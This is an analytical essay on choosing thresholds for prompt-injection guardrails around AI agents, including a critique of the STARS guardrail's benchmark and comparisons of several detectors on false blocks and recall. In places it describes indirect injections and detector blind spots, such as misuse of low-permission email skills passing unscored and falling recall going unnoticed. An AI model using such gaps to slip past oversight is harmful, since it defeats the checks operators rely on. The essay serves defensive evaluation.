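A risk score doesn't block anything by itself, and Kang and colleagues separate POLAR's score from the policy that approves, rejects or escalates an action. Somebody still has to choose a threshold, which affects the number of false blocks. In the 1,000-call example, the same raw scores produce 59 false blocks at a threshold of 0.8 and 9 at a threshold of 0.95.

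Postponing the choice of threshold helps if the operator knows more than the guardrail's developer about how much harm a false block does, as is often the case. It helps less if the operator keeps the default or chooses a threshold by an objective that hides the trade-off between misses and false blocks. Ding and colleagues chose FlexGuard's fitted thresholds by F1, which reintroduced F1's implicit weighting of the two errors at the second stage. To avoid this, an operator has to state how harmful each error is or set a limit on false blocks, just as a threshold-first developer does.

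## A direct comparison on the same guardrail

Both approaches end with a threshold, but the order of the work matters to users if it changes how many legitimate calls the guardrail blocks. Zhang and colleagues applied both selection rules to the same guardrail, STARS, and the same list of candidate settings. On a held-out set of indirect injections, the threshold-first setting caught about half of the malicious calls but blocked a third of the legitimate ones. The continuous-risk-first setting caught about a sixth of the malicious calls and blocked no legitimate ones.

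Much of the difference comes from where the thresholds ended up, which Zhang and colleagues' criteria for continuous-risk-first selection can't explain. The result is therefore weaker evidence for tuning the risk score first than it appears.

### How STARS scores a call

STARS checks each call an agent proposes to make to a skill, an installable tool such as a file reader or an email sender. Zhang and colleagues distinguish what a skill can do from what a particular call is likely to do. For example, a skill that runs shell commands is harmless when the user wants a list of local files, but dangerous when the agent picks it after reading a web page with instructions to collect passwords and send them elsewhere.

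The static score depends on the skill's permissions, risky wording in its description and how trustworthy its source is, but not on the request. Code execution and database access have a weight of 1.00, file reading and writing 0.65, and email 0.24. The score can't exceed 0.40.

The request-conditioned score covers the particular call. Two of its signals come from the text: risky intent in the request, and sensitive arguments or outgoing content. Three more come from the context: untrusted earlier tool results, risk that has built up over the agent's previous steps, and untrusted content flowing into an action such as sending a message. A rule-based scorer combines them, leaving out an optional term that the default settings switch off:

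request-conditioned score = text evidence + 0.25 × gate × context evidence

The gate keeps context from raising the score much unless the request and the skill fit together.

The two scores cover different ranges, so STARS rescales each to run from 0 to 1, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the validation data as the ends. It then takes a weighted average:

fused score = w_static × static score + w_request × request-conditioned score

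The weights on the two scores add up to 1, so choosing one sets the other. Two thresholds on the fused score separate the calls that STARS allows, escalates and blocks. A developer therefore has three values to choose.

### The test cases and their risk targets

Zhang and colleagues built SIA-Bench, a benchmark of 3,000 records. Each record contains a user request, a proposed skill call, the information available before the call would run, and a label of allow, escalate or block. They used templates and a language model to produce variations on a pool of seed cases. They kept all variations from one source group in the same split, so near-copies of a tuning case can't appear in a test.

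| Split | Records | Source groups | Allow | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,600 | 897 | 888 | 443 | 269 |
| Validation | 500 | 163 | 276 | 139 | 85 |
| Locked test | 450 | 151 | 248 | 126 | 76 |
| Held-out indirect injection | 450 | 102 | 234 | 52 | 164 |

The locked test has the same mix of attack types as the training data. The held-out split contains only indirect prompt injection, which appears in no other split, so it tests the guardrail on an unfamiliar type of attack.

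None of the 450 records in the held-out split belongs to the benchmark's benign family, so all 234 calls labelled "allow" come from injection scenarios in which the right decision was still to let the call run. These calls are useful for testing whether a guardrail wrongly blocks legitimate calls near an attack, but they don't represent ordinary office work, where it might block far fewer calls. The locked test includes 187 records from the benign family.

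To measure the quality of the score, Zhang and colleagues needed a numerical risk target for each record. They had no independent human ratings of risk, so they derived targets from the labels. Allow became 0, escalate 0.5 and block 1. They then blended in a second number, based on the attack type, contextual evidence, permissions and strength of evidence:

target = 0.65 × label value + 0.35 × heuristic value

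A call labelled "block" with a heuristic value of 0.8 would have a target of 0.65 + 0.28 = 0.93.

The heuristic uses some of the same kinds of information as STARS, which could make the guardrail look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because the targets have a correlation of at least 0.999 with the label values alone, and Zhang and colleagues found that other blends left the comparison between their main methods largely unchanged. Still, the study measures calibration against a constructed target, while an operator who wants to use the cost rule needs scores that match the observed frequency of attacks.

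For the ranking measures, a record is high-risk if its target is at least 0.7. The blend gives every "escalate" record a target below 0.7, so only "block" records count as positives. The reported malicious recall rates, however, fit only if the denominator includes both "escalate" and "block" records. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the 126 "escalate" cases in the locked test as negatives when they measure ranking but as positives when they measure recall.

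### Two settings from the same candidates

Both selection rules searched the same grid, which combined 21 weights for the static score (from 0 to 1) with escalation thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and blocking thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95, all in steps of 0.05. If the escalation threshold must be lower than the blocking threshold, there are 140 valid pairs, and 21 × 140 gives the 2,940 candidates that Zhang and colleagues report.

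These are the two settings chosen on the validation split, with their results there:

| | Continuous-risk-first | Threshold-first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of static score | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Weight of request-conditioned score | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Escalation threshold | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Blocking threshold | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.3054 | 0.3054 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.0324 | 0.1182 |
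| Weighted mean absolute error | 0.3062 | 0.2970 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.2793 | 0.4468 |
| False-block rate | 0.0000 | 0.2029 |
| "Task completion" | 0.9384 | 0.7174 |

Even on score quality, neither setting is better on every measure. The continuous-risk-first setting has a much lower calibration error, but the threshold-first setting is slightly closer to the risk targets on average, as measured by weighted mean absolute error.

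The two settings can treat the same call differently. Suppose a powerful skill has the maximum static score, 0.40, and the request-conditioned score is a fairly low 0.10. The paper's default rescaling changes these to 0.99 and 0.31. The continuous-risk-first setting gives a fused score of 0.69 and escalates the call. The threshold-first setting gives a lower score, 0.55, but blocks the call because its blocking threshold is only 0.35.

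Under the threshold-first setting, a skill with the maximum static score reaches 0.348 even when nothing in the request or context is suspicious. The guardrail would escalate every such call, and the slightest additional evidence would turn the escalation into a block. This could stop a lot of legitimate work.

The continuous-risk-first setting has the opposite weakness. The request-conditioned score can contribute at most 0.45 to the fused score, so it can't reach even the escalation threshold on its own. If a skill's rescaled static score is below 0.27, the guardrail allows every call to it, however suspicious the context. Blocking requires a rescaled static score of at least 0.55. An injection that misuses a skill with modest permissions would therefore get through. Email may be one such skill, because its permission weight is low.

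### Recovering the counts

Zhang and colleagues then applied the two settings, unchanged, to the locked test and the held-out split:

| Split | Selection | Malicious recall | False-block rate | "Task completion" | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Threshold-first | 0.5185 | 0.3376 | 0.5128 | 0.3749 | 0.1735 |
| Held-out | Continuous-risk-first | 0.1574 | 0.0000 | 0.8889 | 0.2699 | 0.0981 |
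| Locked test | Threshold-first | 0.2376 | 0.1532 | 0.7258 | 0.2884 | 0.1518 |
| Locked test | Continuous-risk-first | 0.0248 | 0.0000 | 0.9194 | 0.2303 | 0.0807 |

The numbers of calls behind these rates follow by arithmetic from the size of each split:

| Split | Selection | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Legitimate calls escalated | Legitimate calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
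| Held-out | Threshold-first | 112 of 216 | 79 of 234 | 35 | 120 |
| Held-out | Continuous-risk-first | 34 of 216 | 0 of 234 | 26 | 208 |
| Locked test | Threshold-first | 48 of 202 | 38 of 248 | 30 | 180 |
| Locked test | Continuous-risk-first | 5 of 202 | 0 of 248 | 20 | 228 |

The escalation column assumes that "task completion" means the share of legitimate calls that the guardrail neither blocked nor escalated, although the name suggests finished tasks. This interpretation fits the data because each SIA-Bench record is a single proposed call, and the continuous-risk-first setting has a rate below 1 although it blocked no legitimate calls. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks in enterprise agents, measures benign admission and task success separately. Its benign admission rate counts any unnecessary block, rewrite or escalation as a failure, and its task success rate counts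 the legitimate workflows that finish. The STARS figure corresponds to benign admission.

The macro-F1 scores and ranking results together imply that "malicious recall" counts malicious calls the guardrail escalated for review as well as those it blocked. STARS has three possible actions, so macro-F1 is presumably the average of three F1 scores. On the locked test, the continuous-risk-first score of 0.2303 fits if the guardrail allowed 228 legitimate and 197 malicious calls, escalated one call correctly and blocked none correctly. If only blocks counted as catches, just one set of counts would give 0.2303, and it would put 13 calls labelled "block" among the 38 highest scores. That contradicts the ranking results, which put only nine among the highest 45.

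So the recall figures include escalations but the false-block rates don't, which makes the guardrail look more discriminating than it is. Counting both kinds of interruption for both kinds of call gives a fairer picture:

| Split | Selection | Malicious calls interrupted | Legitimate calls interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Threshold-first | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| Held-out | Continuous-risk-first | 15.7% | 11.1% |
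| Locked test | Threshold-first | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Locked test | Continuous-risk-first | 2.5% | 8.1% |

On the locked test, both settings interrupted legitimate calls more often than malicious ones. On the held-out split, both did slightly better than chance. The threshold-first setting found many more attacks there, mostly because it interrupted 226 of the 450 calls, against 60 for the continuous-risk-first setting, rather than because it was better at telling attacks from legitimate calls.

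On the locked test, the macro-F1 score implies that the continuous-risk-first setting blocked at most two of 450 calls, and none of the 76 it should have blocked. Its zero false blocks therefore look less impressive, since a guardrail that blocks almost nothing will have few false blocks.

The guardrail made no false blocks on the 234 legitimate calls in the sample, but it could still make some in use. If those calls were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1.3% at 95% confidence, which is up to about 1,300 false blocks a day on an agent platform that handles 100,000 legitimate calls a day. The calls aren't fully independent, because 348 of the 450 held-out records are variations on other cases and all 450 come from 102 source groups. If each group effectively counted as one case, the limit would be closer to 3%.

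### When the extra catches are worth the false blocks

On the held-out split, the threshold-first setting catches 78 more malicious calls than the continuous-risk-first setting and blocks 79 more legitimate ones. In the benchmark, where 48% of calls are malicious, that trade is worth making if a miss is even slightly worse than a false block, but few real deployments see nearly as high a proportion of attacks.

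Suppose that 1% of calls are malicious and that the held-out rates still apply. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 are malicious and 9,900 are legitimate. The threshold-first setting catches about 36 more attacks and blocks about 3,342 more legitimate calls. Leaving escalations aside, the expected-cost rule then favours it only if

cost of a miss / cost of a false block > 3,342 / 36.1 ≈ 93

A developer who considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false block would narrowly choose the threshold-first setting, while one who considers it 50 times as bad would choose the score-first setting. The ratio at which the two settings are equally good is about 8 if 10% of calls are malicious, and about 930 if 0.1% are. With the locked test rates and 1% of calls malicious, it is about 71.

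Escalations of legitimate calls hardly change the result. If each counts as a tenth of a false block, the break-even ratio rises from 93 to 94. Escalated attacks could matter more, because the calculation treats an attack as stopped once the guardrail holds it, but a reviewer may approve it by mistake. Each such approval reduces the benefit of the extra catches.

With a 1% base rate, the threshold-first setting is the best of these three options only when a miss is between 93 and about 136 times as bad as a false block. Above that range, the developer would do better to block every call. An operator who can justify blocking a third of legitimate calls is therefore close to being better off without the agent.

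In the same 10,000 calls, the continuous-risk-first setting would still escalate about 1,100 legitimate ones to catch about 16 attacks.

### What decided the thresholds

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate of intervention to continuous-risk-first selection. This method ranks candidates by the area under the precision-recall curve, by recall and precision among the 10% of calls with the highest scores, and by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It breaks ties by calibration error and weighted mean absolute error.

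All of these measures depend only on the score, so moving a threshold doesn't change them. For each choice of weights, all 140 pairs of thresholds therefore tie, even after both tie-breakers. The stated criteria could have been used to choose the weights, but not to choose an escalation threshold of 0.60 over one of 0.05.

Something else must have decided between the tied candidates, and Zhang and colleagues don't state what. The selected escalation threshold is the highest in the grid, so perhaps a further rule favoured fewer interruptions, or perhaps the program kept the first or last of the tied candidates. The code they link to might show which. If there was a further rule about interruptions, then the low false-block rate of the supposedly continuous-risk-first setting comes from a judgement about decisions, which is how threshold-first selection works.

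Another result in the paper supports this suspicion. STARS's default settings use the same weights as the continuous-risk-first setting, 0.55 and 0.45, but have thresholds of 0.10 for escalation and 0.70 for blocking. In a separate experiment on fixing problems after the guardrail flags them, the fusion policy flagged 326 of the 450 held-out calls and 230 of the 450 locked-test calls. If that experiment used the defaults, a guardrail with the same weights can interrupt 72% or 13% of held-out calls, depending on its thresholds.

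Zhang and colleagues also don't state the objective used for threshold-first tuning. Macro-F1 is a plausible guess, since the selected setting raised it from 0.28 to 0.45 on the validation split. A nearly inactive guardrail does badly on three-way macro-F1 because its F1 scores for escalating and blocking are close to zero. Malicious calls also make up 45% of the validation data, so an objective that isn't adjusted for the real base rate does little to discourage false blocks.

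But a threshold-first developer doesn't have to use that objective and could limit false blocks instead. The selected setting blocked 56 of the 276 legitimate calls in the validation split, so a limit of 1%, or even 10%, would have ruled it out before either test. The continuous-risk-first setting was in the same list of candidates and had no false blocks, so threshold-first selection with such a limit could have chosen it, or another setting within the limit that caught more attacks.

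Other guardrails have clearer rules for their thresholds. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that also has separate thresholds for holding and blocking an agent's action. Its developers set both from the scores of safe runs and an allowance for false alerts, which is stricter for blocks. FlexGuard's F1 rule has drawbacks, but Ding and colleagues at least state it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guardrail that lets an action run, asks the user or refuses. The operator sets its single threshold by hand and may need some trial and error to find a good value. None of these papers compares the two selection approaches, but in each case a false block can be traced to somebody's choice.

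### A weak score and figures that don't match

STARS's score ranks calls labelled "block" above other calls only slightly better than chance, which limits what any threshold can achieve. On the locked test, 76 of 450 records are labelled "block", and a guardrail that gave every call the same score would have a precision-recall area equal to that share, 0.169. STARS reaches 0.1935 in the comparison of selectors. Its 45 highest-scoring calls include nine of the 76, while a random choice of 45 would include between seven and eight on average.

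The ranking is better on the held-out split. The area is 0.4493, compared with 0.364 for a constant score, and 25 of the 45 highest-scoring calls are labelled "block", compared with about 16 by chance. So the score is somewhat useful for deciding which calls a reviewer should look at first, the use Zhang and colleagues recommend. It's much less suited to automatic blocking, because beyond those top calls it barely separates attacks from legitimate work.

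The comparison might be very different with a better score. If the score separated most attacks from most legitimate calls, a developer could set the threshold between the two groups, and either selection rule might find it. This score separates them poorly, so catching many more attacks means blocking many more legitimate calls, and any difference in how the two rules weigh those errors has a large effect on the result.

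The identical ranking results are harder to explain. The two settings weight the static and request-conditioned scores differently, yet their precision-recall areas and Spearman correlations match to four decimal places on the validation split and both tests. Different weights should normally rank some calls differently. For example, suppose one call has rescaled scores of 0.99 and 0.31, and another has 0.40 and 0.80. The continuous-risk-first weights give the first call 0.68 and the second 0.58, while the threshold-first weights give them 0.55 and 0.66, which reverses their order.

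The ranking figures could match exactly if few pairs of calls are like this, or if they were computed from a score that doesn't depend on the weights. But Zhang and colleagues also report that weighting the request-conditioned score more heavily improves the ranking on the validation split. They don't explain how this fits with the identical figures, so their claim that both selectors preserve the same ranking needs checking.

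The results for the fused score also differ between the paper's main results and its comparison of selectors:

| Fused score | Main results | Continuous-risk-first setting |
|---|---|---|
| Locked test, precision-recall area | 0.204 | 0.1935 |
| Locked test, calibration error | 0.277 | 0.0807 |
| Held-out, precision-recall area | 0.439 | 0.4493 |
| Held-out, calibration error | 0.298 | 0.0981 |

The paper lists weights of 0.55 and 0.45 as the defaults for its main runs, the same as in the continuous-risk-first setting, and thresholds can't affect these measures, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. In the main results, the request-conditioned score alone has a slightly lower calibration error than the fused score on the held-out split (0.289 against 0.298). In the appendix, where the fused figures match those of the continuous-risk-first setting, the fused score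 has a much lower error than the request-conditioned score (0.098 against 0.331).

Fusion also raises the held-out precision-recall area by different amounts, from 0.405 to 0.439 in the main results but only from 0.4429 to 0.4493 in the appendix. These discrepancies don't change the counts of blocked calls, but they make it hard to know which version of the score the two selectors were tuning.

### Same ranking, different false blocks

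If the reported figures are right, two settings of one guardrail can look the same on every ranking measure in the paper even though one produces 79 false blocks and the other produces none. This supports the threshold-first argument that developers have to check the guardrail's decisions as well as its score.

The comparison also supports the main objection to threshold-first selection. The search for good decisions covered 2,940 candidates and chose a setting that blocked one in five legitimate calls on the validation data and one in three on the held-out attacks. Whatever the objective was, it evidently put no strict limit on false blocks.

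The comparison is much weaker evidence that tuning the risk score first reduces false blocks. Zhang and colleagues describe thresholds as a separate choice that depends on what a deployment needs, and their results fit that view better than the view that one selector beats the other. A fairer test would give both selectors the same limit, such as a 1% false-block rate on the validation data. The threshold-first selector would pick the candidate that caught the most attacks within the limit. The continuous-risk-first selector would first set the weights by ranking and calibration, then choose thresholds. Any remaining difference in recall or false blocks on new data would come from whether the threshold or the risk score was tuned first.

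## Whether a threshold chosen in testing holds on live traffic

Limiting false blocks to 1% in validation data protects users only if the rate stays near 1% on live requests. In STARS, the false-block rate for the threshold-first setting rose from 20% on the validation split to 34% on the held-out injections.

Live traffic can differ from test data in its base rate, its legitimate text and its attacks. If only one of these changes, a fixed threshold is affected as follows:

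| What changes | Malicious recall | False-block rate | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Legitimate text | Same | Changes | Changes | Usually changes |
| Attacks | Changes | Same | Changes | Usually changes |

Recall depends only on how attacks score, and the false-block rate depends only on how legitimate cases score. A change in the proportion of attacks to legitimate cases therefore doesn't affect either rate, but it does affect precision and calibration.

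Scores calibrated in testing can be far off on live traffic if attacks are rarer there. Suppose a guardrail is calibrated on a test set that is half attacks, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a call is malicious. If attacks make up only 1% of live traffic and nothing else changes, those odds fall by a factor of 99, and only about 4% of calls with that score are malicious. An operator who considers a false block four times as bad as a miss would set the threshold at 0.8 and block many calls that are almost certainly legitimate. The operator can correct the odds by the same factor, but only if they know the share of attacks in live traffic.

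A falling base rate of attacks can also make a detector look better calibrated than it is. Scoring an attack near zero is a serious mistake, but when attacks are rare, it adds little to an average over all cases. *Confidently Wrong* reports results for the larger of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 detectors on 60 harmful injections and 778 ordinary documents. The calibration error was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the injections alone.

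### The same guardrail at a lower base rate

Suppose a developer can run a guardrail at either of two operating points:

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-block rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Macro-F1, half of requests malicious | 0.925 | 0.844 |
| Macro-F1, 1% of requests malicious | 0.618 | 0.817 |
| Precision, 1% malicious | 15% | 59% |
| False blocks in 100,000 requests, 1% malicious | 4,950 | 495 |
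| Missed attacks in 100,000 requests, 1% malicious | 100 | 300 |

A developer who maximises macro-F1 on a balanced test set chooses threshold A. When 1% of inputs are attacks, threshold B has the higher macro-F1, and A produces ten times as many false blocks as B. The two thresholds have equal macro-F1 when about 14% of inputs are attacks.

At a 1% base rate, B avoids 4,455 false blocks compared with A but misses 200 more attacks, so A is still better for an operator who considers a miss more than about 22 times as bad as a false block. The problem with macro-F1 is that its ranking of A and B reverses as the base rate changes, even if the operator's view of the harm stays the same. A 1% limit on false blocks would rule out A at every base rate.

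In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their own company's detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. The threshold with the highest F1 (98.7%) had a false-positive rate of 4.2%. The best threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 1% had an F1 of 97.4%. About 73% of the samples were attacks, judging from a chance baseline they report. If only 1% were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the ranking would reverse, with an F1 of about 32% at the first threshold and 65% at the second. The stricter threshold's precision would fall from 99.6% to about 49%.

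### How common attacks are in practice

Test sets are a poor guide to how common attacks are in live traffic. Attacks make up 47% of the benchmark compiled for *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) and 88% of the test set used in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). Lan and colleagues say their mix doesn't reflect production traffic and warn against applying their overall calibration and cost figures to a deployment.

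Scans of the public web provide some evidence of how common prompt injections are. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known attack phrases. The researchers call their result a lower bound, since the search could miss disguised or non-English injections and the archive may underrepresent pages behind a login. Even an exact count of infected pages wouldn't give the share of tool results that are malicious, because agents read some pages far more often than others and also read private email and documents.

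Operators can sample their own traffic, but rare attacks are hard to count. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains one attack on average, and more than a third of samples that size contain none. The same sample is much more useful for estimating the false-block rate, because nearly all of its requests are legitimate.

### Frozen thresholds on new test sets

Akinrele and Gowda tested what happens when the text changes as well. They trained detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets of harmful requests and injections, and chose each detector's threshold to maximise macro-F1 on 149 validation prompts. They then froze the thresholds and applied them to a test from the same sources and to three new ones:

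- 384 harmful requests and 384 ordinary instructions
- 339 injections and 339 "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a standard benchmark

The detectors included RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and TF-IDF, a much simpler method that weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. The results are averages over three splits of the original data.

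| Test | Measure | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources | Macro-F1 | 0.954 | 0.935 | 0.595 |
| | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Harmful requests | Macro-F1 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.496 |
| | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Hard negatives | Macro-F1 | 0.636 | 0.731 | 0.808 |
| | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
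| Standard injections | Macro-F1 | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.673 |
| | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 0.954 on the original test to between 0.636 and 0.748 on the new ones. Very little of the fall comes from the change in the share of attacks, which was 73% in the original test and half in the new ones. With the same error rates on a balanced test, RoBERTa's macro-F1 would still have been between 0.93 and 0.98. The scores also separated attacks from benign prompts less well, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.98 to between 0.83 and 0.87, so a better threshold could have recovered only part of the loss.

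The best detector also depends on the measure. On the hard negatives, TF-IDF has the highest macro-F1, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. DeBERTa's lead is uncertain because its recall at that rate has a standard deviation of 0.19 across the three splits.

The test from the original sources has only 40 harmless prompts, too few to measure performance at a 1% false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda also found the recall at that rate from each test's own ROC curve, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each test using its labels. An operator who carried over a threshold from validation data might get a very different false-positive rate.

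The fall in macro-F1 also does not show whether users would see more false blocks. RoBERTa's macro-F1 and its accuracy of 0.67 on the hard negatives roughly fit a detector that misses 62% of attacks and blocks 5% of harmless prompts, but they fit one that misses 5% of attacks and blocks 62% of harmless prompts equally well.

On the original sources, TF-IDF had a ROC area of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 60%, below the 73% that flagging every prompt would have achieved. A threshold that maximised macro-F1 on similar validation data should have done much better, and Akinrele and Gowda don't explain why it didn't.

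Lan and colleagues fixed all their settings, then ran a larger test with 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless cases. At the default threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught only 7% of attacks and blocked 10% of harmless cases. Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, caught 35% of attacks and blocked 5% of harmless cases. Even with thresholds chosen from the test results themselves, none of the four detectors caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

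The low recall may partly reflect how Lan and colleagues assembled the test. About 86% of the attacks come from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, while 97% of the harmless cases come from PIDS-Bench. Overall recall was therefore measured mostly on one kind of text and the overall false-positive rate mostly on another, so an application that handles only one kind could get quite different results.

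Jev was trained to produce calibrated probabilities, but its calibration error on this test was 0.541, hardly better than the 0.571 of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model after temperature scaling. The training evidently didn't make Jev's probabilities accurate on this mix.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Guardrails are especially likely to block legitimate text by mistake when it contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". For example, a user might ask how to make a spreadsheet ignore blank cells. Researchers call these errors over-defence. In 2024, Li and Liu introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts with trigger words, to measure over-defence. They introduced it with InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), a detector designed to make fewer of these errors.

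Akinrele and Gowda used the NotInject prompts as hard negatives, and one of their comparisons shows how over-defence can arise. They added flags for attack cues, such as override language and references to system prompts, to a TF-IDF model. On the hard negatives, this reduced the model's macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62 and its recall at 1% false positives from 23% to 1%. But the flags improved macro-F1 on test data from the original sources, so a developer who looked only at that data would have kept them.

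They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf toolkit whose injection scanner uses the ProtectAI-v2 classifier. On the hard negatives, it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. On the standard injections, it had the highest recall of the detectors compared at that rate, and its macro-F1 of 0.724 was close to the best result, 0.730. An operator who ran only the standard test would not have seen the problem with trigger words.

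*Confidently Wrong* measures the false blocks directly. Each detector's threshold there gives a 1% false-block rate on 399 harmless prompts. The study then applies the same thresholds to other harmless text:

| Share of harmless text blocked | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
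| Harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

A nominal 1% limit thus produced false-block rates from 0.1% to 46%. An office agent routinely handles emails and tables, so the 39.7% false-block rate on them is at least as worrying as the result on NotInject, which Li and Liu designed to be difficult. The thresholds were also fragile, because only about four of the 399 prompts scored above each one, and the threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model was 0.004.

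The Qwen judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to look for injections, had the opposite problem on emails and tables. Its false-block rate was only a tenth of the 1% limit, but it missed 81% of injections that hijacked the task, for example by telling the model to translate its output. Its ROC area on this task was 0.91, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more attacks within the limit. ProtectAI-v2 had an area of 0.42, worse than chance, so moving its threshold would have helped little. When traffic changes, an operator can fix a badly placed threshold only if the score still ranks attacks above legitimate text, which is a good reason to pay attention to the risk score.

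Fomin, of the security company Zenity, suggests that one reason detectors fail on unfamiliar text is that they learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. He trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It might learn that anything formatted like a corporate email is safe. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

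When prompts from every dataset appeared in both training and test data, one of Fomin's classifiers had an ROC area of 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn, the area fell to 0.912. Across his four main language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Results on a randomly chosen test split are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on a new customer's documents. Some of the drop may come from differences in the scores' scale, since Fomin pooled scores from classifiers trained on different data, but a change of scale would also make a threshold less reliable.

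### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Some published false-block rates are too low because researchers chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure the rates. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev to screen for harmful requests rather than prompt injections, and searched for the best thresholds on all 970 of their test prompts. They acknowledge this limitation and call the thresholds exploratory.

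In a small check, they also chose a threshold on 60% of the prompts, allowing the system to refuse at most 10% of the harmless ones, and then applied it to the remaining 40%. It refused 14 out of 100 harmless prompts there, or 14.0%. With so few prompts, chance could easily account for the difference, so a threshold can exceed its limit on new data even when the type of text hasn't changed.

Goehausen and Sousa split their data five ways and each time chose a threshold that maximised F1. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, nearly half the scale, although F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. That range is hard to reconcile with their description of the thresholds as tightly clustered. When F1 varies this little across thresholds, small chance differences in the validation data can determine which threshold is chosen, and therefore how many false blocks occur.

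In one passage they say they chose their stricter threshold on validation data separate from the rows they scored, but elsewhere they describe searching the same held-out predictions that produce the headline results. If the second description is right, the 1.0% false-positive rate holds by construction, as it does for the original prompts in *Confidently Wrong*.

### Comparing guardrails at the same false-positive rate

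A difference in thresholds alone can make one guardrail look better than another. To remove this effect, evaluators can match the false-positive rates, adjusting the thresholds until both guardrails block the same share of legitimate cases, and then compare recall.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared a single threshold with a tiered system that checks the model's answer when a request gets an intermediate score. At the original settings, the tiered system refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, against 10.8% for the single threshold, but let the model answer more harmful ones (5.6% against 2.4%). When they raised the single threshold until it also refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the model answered 4.6% of harmful ones, fewer than with the tiered system. Retuning the tiers as well lowered the tiered system's figure to 3.9%. On held-out prompts, the two systems had identical results.

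Goehausen and Sousa compared their detector with commercial and academic rivals at matched false-positive rates. On one dataset of direct injections, at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, their detector had an F1 of 88.7%, against 82.3% for Lakera Guard. On some datasets, the choice of threshold made a large difference. On their BIPIA sample of 125 cases, the detector's F1 rose from 80.2% at the global threshold to 91.9% at a threshold with no false positives, so the global threshold was stricter than necessary for that text.

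However, this comparison favours their own detector. They took rivals' results from earlier publications but chose their detector's matched threshold on the same rows they scored it on, which they acknowledge slightly overstates its F1. Except in the comparison with Lakera Guard, they also left out matched results whenever the new threshold would have lowered their detector's score, so the remaining matched results alone give too favourable an impression.

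Matching makes comparisons fairer, but it adjusts the threshold to the test, so it can't show whether the threshold will hold. Checking that requires freezing the threshold and applying it to a second set of legitimate text, as *Confidently Wrong* does.

### Which failures an operator would notice

An operator can count blocks without labelling anything. The share of traffic that the guardrail blocks is

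base rate × malicious recall + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate

At point B, with 1% of requests malicious, the guardrail blocks about 1.2% of traffic, made up of 0.7% that is malicious and 0.495% that is legitimate. If the company connects the agent to a new document store and the false-block rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the guardrail blocks about 5.7% of traffic, nearly five times as much as before. Users would probably complain as well.

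If attackers instead change their methods and recall falls from 70% to 20%, the blocked share drops only from 1.2% to 0.7%, which operators could easily mistake for a week with fewer attacks. Operators are therefore likely to notice when a threshold becomes too strict for their users' text and raise it, but much less likely to notice when it stops catching attacks. They need to run known and newly collected attacks through the guardrail regularly to detect that.

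## What blocks and reviews do to an agent's task

The false-block rate is measured per call or prompt, but users care about whether their task gets done. A task may take dozens of calls, and the guardrail could block any of them by mistake. Depending on what the agent does next, one false block can delay the task by a second or make it fail.

### False blocks over a whole task

If a guardrail blocks each legitimate call with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n calls is

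1 − (1 − f)^n

| False-block rate per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
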